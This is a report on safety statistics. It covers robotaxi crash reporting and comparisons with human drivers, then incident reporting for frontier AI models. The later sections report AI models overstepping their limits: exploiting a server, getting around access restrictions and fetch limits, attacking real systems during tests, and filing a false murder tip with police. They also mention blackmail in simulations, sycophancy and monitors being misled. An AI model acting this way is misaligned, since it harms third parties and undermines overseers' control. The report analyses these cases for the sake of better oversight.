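| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
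| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified it. A crash must also be reported if the automated vehicle hit nothing but allegedly contributed to a collision between others. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

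The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, operators of automated driving systems had to report minor contact whatever the cost of the damage, and companies had to file monthly reports even if they had nothing to add. Two companies responsible for the same car often both reported the same crash. The current version removed these duties, and companies now update a report only when they receive new information. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

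The change makes trends harder to follow. If another driver lightly scratches a stopped robotaxi, the robotaxi's operator no longer has to tell NHTSA, so the number of reports could have fallen after June 2025 without any improvement in safety. Analysts can avoid the problem by counting only crashes that were reportable both before and after the change, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

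The order runs until April 2028. Mondaq reported that the previous version was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule.

### California's rules

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles on its public roads to file Form OL 316 after any crash that causes death, injury or property damage. There is no minimum amount of damage, so companies must report even light scratches, which the federal order now leaves out.

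A state law passed in 2024 also deals with some failures that don't involve a crash. Police had no way to ticket a car without a driver, but from July 2026 the law lets them issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule.

### Crash counts without miles

The federal reports mainly lack exposure data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

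Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had this problem in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads, happened under manual control or had no usable description left 736. Waymo's cars were in 488 of these, and 141 involved cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which has since closed. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate its crash rate. They couldn't do this for Cruise, so they couldn't say which company had the better record.

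Reporting also depends on what a company knows. A robotaxi records its surroundings and sends the data to its operator. Most cars with Level 2 systems are privately owned, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports that the system was on. A carmaker with better data links could therefore report more crashes than a competitor with equally safe cars.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Tesla withholds almost all the important information, including the descriptions, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

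City-wide totals are a poor substitute for a company's own crash rate. Streetsblog NYC (2026) pointed out that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023, although Waymo has run a service there since 2020. But in 2023 Waymo drove about 6.5 million driverless miles in the Phoenix area, less than 0.03% of the roughly 24 billion miles that people drove on the same kinds of road. With so small a share, Waymo's cars could not have visibly changed the number of deaths in the city, whether they were perfect or fairly bad.

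### Making the comparison fair

Once the mileage is available, the crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers have to use the same unit. In 2022, Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 instead would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

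The human and driverless crash rates should also come from similar roads. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo had driven few driverless miles on them, so Waymo left them out of the human figures, as did Teoh and colleagues. Within a city, crowded central streets tend to have more crashes than quiet suburbs, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most.

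NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, and an even larger share of crashes that only damage property. Robotaxi companies have to report nearly every crash, so comparing reported crashes directly would be unfair to them. An analyst can correct for this by adding an estimate of the unreported human crashes, as Waymo does for injuries, or by removing the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, as Teoh and colleagues did.

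Counting only severe crashes makes missing reports less of a problem but leaves fewer crashes to count. Comparing injury rates can also unfairly favor robotaxis, since an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' crash comparison were empty. Counting airbag deployments avoids this bias because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

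Both analyses include crashes that were someone else's fault. Courts and insurers often disagree about fault, and human crash databases include many blameless drivers. Ignoring fault also prevents a company from dismissing every rear-end collision as the other driver's mistake. If a robotaxi often brakes for no good reason, the cars behind will hit it more often, even though their drivers will usually be legally at fault.

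Understanding AI looked at who did what in 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 |

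These descriptions come from Waymo, but they are consistent with Teoh and colleagues' finding that the automated car was seldom the striking vehicle. Knowing who was at fault is not enough, however, because some of the 48 rear-end crashes followed stops that the Waymo perhaps shouldn't have made, including one for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

The last choice is which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for asking whether robotaxis reduce crashes on today's roads, but a robotaxi can beat it and still drive worse than an attentive person.

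### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues read the description of each of the 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They counted 22% of the crashes as reportable, including those they were unsure about. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement, and found them in 68% of the crashes they had counted as reportable and 16% of the rest.

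For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had about 901,500 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The rate ratio is

1.28 / 4.06 ≈ 0.32,

so Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. To calculate an approximate 95% interval, we take the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends on the two counts:

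√(1/64 + 1/901,500) ≈ 0.125.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.245, and e^0.245 is about 1.28. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.28 gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, or 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, so adding another billion miles of human driving would make almost no difference to the interval.

The interval covers chance but not the researchers' judgement about which crashes to include, which matters much more:

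| Waymo driverless crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row compares every Waymo scrape with only the human crashes that were reported to police, so it isn't a fair comparison. But it shows that a critic and a supporter could get opposite results from the same reports. Waymo's cars would be no better than human drivers only if the researchers had been wrong to exclude about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, which seems very unlikely.

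The results varied between cities:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, where human drivers would have had 1.9 on average. Its 95% interval runs from 87% lower to almost four times as high, so it doesn't show that the cars did worse there. The San Francisco figure is more informative because it is based on more crashes, but its interval still runs from 4% to 56% lower. The human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. If the city's streets are more dangerous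 than those around it, the study understates Waymo's advantage.

Waymo and human drivers also divided their miles differently among the four areas. If human drivers had divided their miles as Waymo did, with their usual crash rate in each area, they would have had about 192 crashes in 50 million miles. That makes Waymo's crash rate 67% lower than theirs instead of 68%, so the different mix of areas hardly affects the overall result.

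The mix of streets could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The researchers had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this. The study also doesn't cover other companies or show how Waymo's cars will perform in new cities. David Harkey, the institute's president, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

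As fleets grow, reading every crash description by hand will soon be impractical. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, and to record the type of each crash and the damage in standard categories. An outside researcher could then calculate a company's crash rate without relying on the company to volunteer its mileage.

### Waymo's analysis of 271 million miles

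Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

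Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected at the human rate. The interval for this reduction, which reflects only chance, is roughly 79% to 85%. The result also depends on the human benchmark's allowance for unreported injuries. Without it, the expected number falls to about 696 and the reduction to 74%. With this much mileage, uncertainty about the benchmark is greater than uncertainty from chance.

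The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Removing the allowance for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's benchmark to about 4.6, so most of the gap must come from other choices, mainly which streets are included and how they are weighted. In Phoenix, the same step lowers the benchmark from 1.95 to 1.33, which matches the institute's figure. Waymo's injury rate there would then be 58% lower than the human rate. This probably understates the difference, because it counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only the human injury crashes that police recorded.

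The airbag result is the most convincing of the three. It needs no adjustment for unreported crashes and doesn't depend on whether the car was empty, yet it shows almost the same reduction as the injury result. It still depends on how Waymo weights the streets.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and this type now makes up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. One explanation is that a car driven cautiously can avoid most collisions in front of it but has little control over the driver behind. Unnecessary braking would also produce this pattern.

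Outsiders can reproduce Waymo's results, because the company publishes its mileage, its benchmark data and the federal report number of each crash. Its methods have also been peer reviewed. But both analyses depend on Waymo for the mileage. If Waymo exaggerated it by 10%, the crash rates would be about 10% too low, which would not overturn either result. Waymo also combines the data from all its software versions, which is a harder problem. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, and a recent update could be worse than earlier versions without changing the total much.

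### What the deaths can show

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. News coverage and crash reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars:

- In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
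- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. The collision threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car. Waymo's report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, says that its car was giving way to a pedestrian.
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

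The first two happened within Waymo's 271 million miles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about six over Waymo's mileage. Two is a third of that, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer than human drivers to 21% more. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes.

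The record therefore suggests, but doesn't quite show, that Waymo's cars have fatal crashes less often than human drivers. If their rate stays at a third of the human rate, the evidence will pass the usual statistical threshold at about 410 million miles, with three fatal crashes. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that mileage in early 2027. An undiscovered fatal crash in the miles already driven would push the date back.

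Kalra and Paddock's benchmark included deaths in crashes that the driver did nothing to cause, so all three crashes belong in the comparison, even though none seems to have begun with a mistake by the Waymo. If they were left out, the company would have driven almost exactly the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But anyone who removes such deaths from Waymo's record has to remove them from the human record too, which lowers the benchmark and raises the mileage needed.

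### Failures without a crash

In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that incidents like this rarely appear in the federal data because they don't involve a collision. The same is true of Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes, which led to the freeway ban in California. A passenger in Miami described a car that reached the edge of its service area, braked abruptly and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes while other drivers swerved around it.

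Some of these failures cause crashes that the safety statistics still leave out. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't equipped for freeways onto Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV pulled around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

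Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA because the order covers crashes that a car may have contributed to without touching anything. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes the crash, both because it happened on a freeway and because nobody hit the Waymo. The second exclusion has a sound reason, since police databases don't list vehicles that weren't hit, so there is no human figure to compare with. But as a result, stopping in a dangerous place counts against Waymo in the comparison only if somebody runs into the stopped car.

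A company could divide the number of these failures by the number of opportunities for them, such as ambulances encountered or closed lanes approached. It would also have to record how long each obstruction lasted, though two minutes in front of an ambulance can matter more than an hour in a quiet side street. Almost no human benchmarks exist for these rates, but a company doesn't need one to see whether its own record is improving.

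Large fleets can also fail all at once. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Crash reports would record each collision separately, but the underlying failure was a single fleet-wide event.

### A recall that didn't end the problem

American drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and children get on or off. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. By early December, Austin's school district had counted 19 similar violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software.

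Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that month. A recall is the legal procedure for correcting a safety defect, and for a software fault the remedy can be an update. When an ordinary carmaker recalls a model, some owners never bring their cars in. A robotaxi company can update every car itself, so if the fault returns, the repair was probably inadequate.

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo passed another stopped school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, lists the incident among its open cases in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. The violation shows that the update did not fully fix the problem, but finding out whether violations had become rarer would require counting the stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update.

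Suppose a city's robotaxis meet 200 stopped school buses each school day and illegally pass one in 1,000, or about one a week. After a repair, they need 3,000 encounters without a violation, or 15 school days, to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all. Showing a tenfold improvement takes 30,000 such encounters, or 150 school days, which is most of a school year.

The investigation into the school-bus violations did not require a crash to begin. The evidence came from a bystander's video and from a school district that had a reason to count the violations. Regulators are less likely to learn of failures that no outsider is watching for.

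### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. It then recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

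The report omitted the dragging, which was the software's own dangerous mistake. It described a robotaxi that another driver's crash had put in an almost impossible position. An investigator who read only that version would have had little reason to ask what the car did next, although every car in the fleet had the same software and might have done the same. The omission would not have changed a crash count, since the event was one crash with one serious injury either way.

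A full account also lets competitors learn from a crash, though they may learn too simple a lesson. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. It then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of the Cruise crash. If so, the better lesson was that a car needs to detect where the person is, because a fixed rule to pull over or stay put will sometimes be wrong.

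## Incident reporting for frontier AI models

A robotaxi operator has to tell NHTSA about any crash that sets off an airbag. The laws on frontier AI models set a much higher threshold for reporting, and most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from accounts that companies chose to publish.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A voluntary EU code of practice describes how providers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act.

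| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
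| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publicity | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report from a new state office | None required |
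| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Only as background to a serious incident |

Under California's law, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

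A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the definition excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. Every developer of a frontier model has a duty to report, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

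Only the last kind of incident could cover a near miss. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A nuclear analyst would have treated the break-in as one of the year's most informative events, but under California's law OpenAI could decide how much to publish about it. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

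The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's law. It also covered events such as a critical failure of a model's controls, if they showed an increased risk of serious harm. The final version is closer to California's, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

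The European code has the most detailed timetable. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates until the matter is resolved and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The report should include any near misses that seem connected to the incident.

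There is no public count yet of the incidents developers have reported. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. Large developers also use it to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state must begin its annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The text of the law on Counsel Stack requires these to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first summary could list no incidents even if there had been many near misses that year.

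### How incidents come to light

A developer can search its own records far more thoroughly than anyone else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also runs automated monitors over transcripts of finished tests. Such monitoring covers only the developer's own systems and the kinds of failure the developer has thought to look for.

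Users notice other failures, as they did when ChatGPT became sycophantic in 2025. But a user who gets a convincing false answer may never find out it was false. Some failures affect people who weren't using the model, and those people may be the first to complain. For example, the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, contacted Anthropic about Claude's use of it.

Outside researchers can find failures that a developer's own tests missed, though usually only in the models and conditions they have access to. The AI Security Institute published its report on Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in August 2026, and Anthropic published a fuller analysis in October. Journalists reach the widest audience, but they are more likely to report a strange or frightening failure than a common, dull one.

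The legal deadlines don't help with slow detection. California's 15-day deadline starts running when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts if the developer doesn't look. One of the four cases in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

On 9 October, the company published a report on less serious cases, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had done four kinds of things on real websites and servers that nobody had intended:

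- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own tool for fetching web pages.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university and that one of the paid sources was a state agency's database. Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

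The best-known case began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it came to a Philadelphia police web page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

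The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. The police called the company's two-month delay in reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip was submitted.

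The delay seems to have come partly from the order in which Anthropic searched. It began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests in which Claude wasn't supposed to have internet access. It later added tests that deliberately gave Claude access, and first looked there for incidents as severe as those it had already found. When it found none, it looked for milder ones. This order was reasonable, but it left a false statement in a police database for most of the summer. The website's own spam filter stopped the tip, and Anthropic can't rely on other sites having one.

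Anthropic notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring catches such actions reliably. The company says the new tools blocked every case in the report, though new kinds of failure will be a harder test. The suspension protects other people's websites, but it makes the tests less like real use, where many agents have internet access. If it lasts, Anthropic will learn less about how its models behave online.

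As Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The false tip could have been one bad submission in 100 runs or one in a million. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, which fits the cases it describes, but readers can't estimate how often similar incidents will happen.

### What public databases count

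Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, usually with a link to a news story, and its editors decide whether to add it. Such a collection can show that a kind of failure has happened before. A hospital about to introduce a chatbot could search it for earlier medical failures and test for each of them. One well-documented case is enough to show what to test for, so it doesn't matter much for this purpose that the collection is incomplete.

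Completeness does matter when a database is used to count failures. The hypothetical assistant fails seriously about 36,500 times a year. If one failure in 10,000 reaches the press, a database will record about four a year. If journalists become twice as interested in the subject, the count will rise to about seven without any change in the assistant. If its developer also halves the failure rate, the count will return to about four, hiding the improvement. Doubling the number of messages would raise the count again. To turn the count into a failure rate, an analyst needs both the exposure, here the number of messages, and the share of failures that get recorded.

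Databases also differ in what they include. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), about a laboratory study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, no real-world harm occurred. The entry is useful to someone looking for warning signs, but counting it alongside real injuries would make the total hard to interpret.

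### What a useful report would contain

New York's law asks for the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. California's requirements are similar, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes them. Neither list includes exposure, which Teoh and colleagues found missing from the federal crash reports. The table shows what a fuller report on the Philadelphia case might contain:

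| Item | The Philadelphia case |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Unpublished; ideally the number of runs and of forms that Claude encountered |
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Operating conditions | Automated internal test on random live websites |
| Severity | No known harm; at worst, a false lead in a murder investigation |
| Barriers that failed | The instructions had a gap, and the model did not hold back |
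| Barriers that worked | The website's spam filter |
| Detection | Company review of transcripts |
| Dates | Submitted on 18 July; police notified on 7 October; date of discovery unpublished |

The right unit of exposure depends on the product. Messages suit a chatbot, but an agent may spend a minute or several days on a single instruction. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A rate per run would count a 34-hour run the same as a five-minute one, so agent-hours would be a better unit.

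A report also has to explain what counts as one incident. Those four incidents involved seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of the same test. A report can easily give both numbers, so that readers can see that the model repeated the attack without treating those four runs as four independent pieces of evidence.

The exact version matters because the four incidents involved four different models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Together, the incidents are a record of Anthropic's testing over several months, but they don't give a failure rate for any product that customers use. All four models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released models, so the entry on barriers should cover those that were switched off as well as those that failed.

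Incident reports would be better with two severity ratings, one for the actual harm and one for the harm that could easily have followed. A false tip that landed in a spam folder did almost no harm, but one that named an innocent neighbour and reached a detective could have done a great deal. The second rating requires judgement, and a company will be tempted to set it low, so investigators need the facts behind it.

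Finally, a first report may be wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic stated that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic then reran the models with altered evidence and, by September, had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that Mythos 5 had been reckless. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote, and says it did so partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The European code's sequence of initial and final reports addresses this problem fairly well, as long as someone compares the two.

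### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

If two separate channels find incidents, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks.

Suppose a company's monitoring finds 80 incidents in a year and users report 50, of which 20 are the same. Users therefore reported 20 of the 80 that monitoring found, or a quarter. If they also reported a quarter of all the other incidents, their 50 reports are a quarter of the total:

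N ≈ 80 × 50 / 20 = 200.

The two channels together found 110 different incidents, so about 90 of an estimated 200 remain undiscovered. The estimated total has a 95% margin of error of about 55 either way, counting only chance variation.

Razzak and Luby (1998) applied the method to road crashes in Karachi, using police records and the logs of an ambulance service. The police had recorded 544 deaths over ten months, but the overlap between the two sources implied at least 972. The police had also recorded only 793 of an estimated 18,936 injuries. By these estimates, police records omitted nearly half of the deaths and about 96% of the injuries.

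The formula assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an incident that one channel finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. AI incidents will often violate this, because a dramatic failure is easy for everyone to notice. Suppose there are really 550 incidents, 100 of them conspicuous and 450 obscure:

| | Conspicuous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 450 | 550 |
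| Found by monitoring | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Reported by users | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Expected overlap | 19.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 200, little more than a third of the true number. Applying the formula to each group separately would fix the problem in principle, but the overlap among the obscure incidents would probably be zero or one, too few for a useful estimate.

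The estimate can also be too high. If monitoring covers only agents and users report mostly on chat, the two sources will rarely find the same incident, even if both are good. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If an analyst recognises only ten of the 20 shared incidents, it doubles to 400. Reports therefore need dates, model versions and an identifier, and somebody has to match them before removing those details. California's emergency office could do this because it receives reports from both developers and the public, but outsiders could not from an anonymised summary.

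In one small real example, Anthropic's wider scan for cybersecurity incidents found all four known ones again and no new ones as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan, so finding them wasn't a blind test.

Both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts, so they may not be independent either. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Two monitors that can be misled by the same argument will tend to miss the same incidents, and the large overlap between the incidents they do find will make the total look almost complete. Complaints from the owners of affected websites are a better second channel,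 because the owners haven't read the model's reasoning.

### Objections to wider reporting

The privacy objection is that a useful report may contain someone's conversation about an illness or a crime. Most items in the table above don't require the conversation itself, so a regulator could receive them routinely. Investigators who need the full text can work under an agreement such as the one Anthropic signed with METR after the cybersecurity incidents, which gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with METR. This kind of agreement suits a few serious cases better than thousands of ordinary ones.

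Security is a stronger reason for holding back details. Criminals can learn from a precise account of how a model broke into a server. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. Software companies usually publish the details of a flaw after they have repaired it. AI developers could do the same, but a trick that works on one language model may work on many others, and no single company can announce that the problem is fixed.

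Companies also worry that their reports will become evidence in lawsuits. Lawmakers could offer some protection for prompt and complete reports, as aviation does for pilots, while leaving companies liable for the harm itself. California relies more on penalties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, such a fine may be much less than a damaging report would cost in court. A fine also works only if the state learns that a report is missing, so protection for employees and outsiders who come forward probably matters more than the size of the fine.

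Another objection is that regulators would receive too many reports to read. At 100 serious failures a day, the hypothetical assistant's developer would file a report about every 15 minutes. The aviation reporting system already receives far more reports than its staff can process. For common failures, the developer could instead send monthly counts with the exposure and a random sample of cases, and file individual reports only for the worst harms and the nearest misses. The present laws, by contrast, could leave a regulator with almost no reports. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure it receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

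The last objection is harder to answer, because some harm can't be traced to any one message. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot for months and gradually stop seeing friends, although no single reply was a failure. Incident reports are poorly suited to catching this kind of harm, so researchers would have to compare groups of people instead. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people develops some condition each year and the chatbot raises that risk by a tenth. Among a million users there would be 1,100 cases instead of 1,000, and nobody could say which 100 were due to the chatbot. A comparison with a million similar non-users would just about detect the difference, which is a little over twice the standard error of 46. But lonely people may be more likely to use the chatbot, so researchers would need to know a lot about both groups before blaming it for the extra cases.
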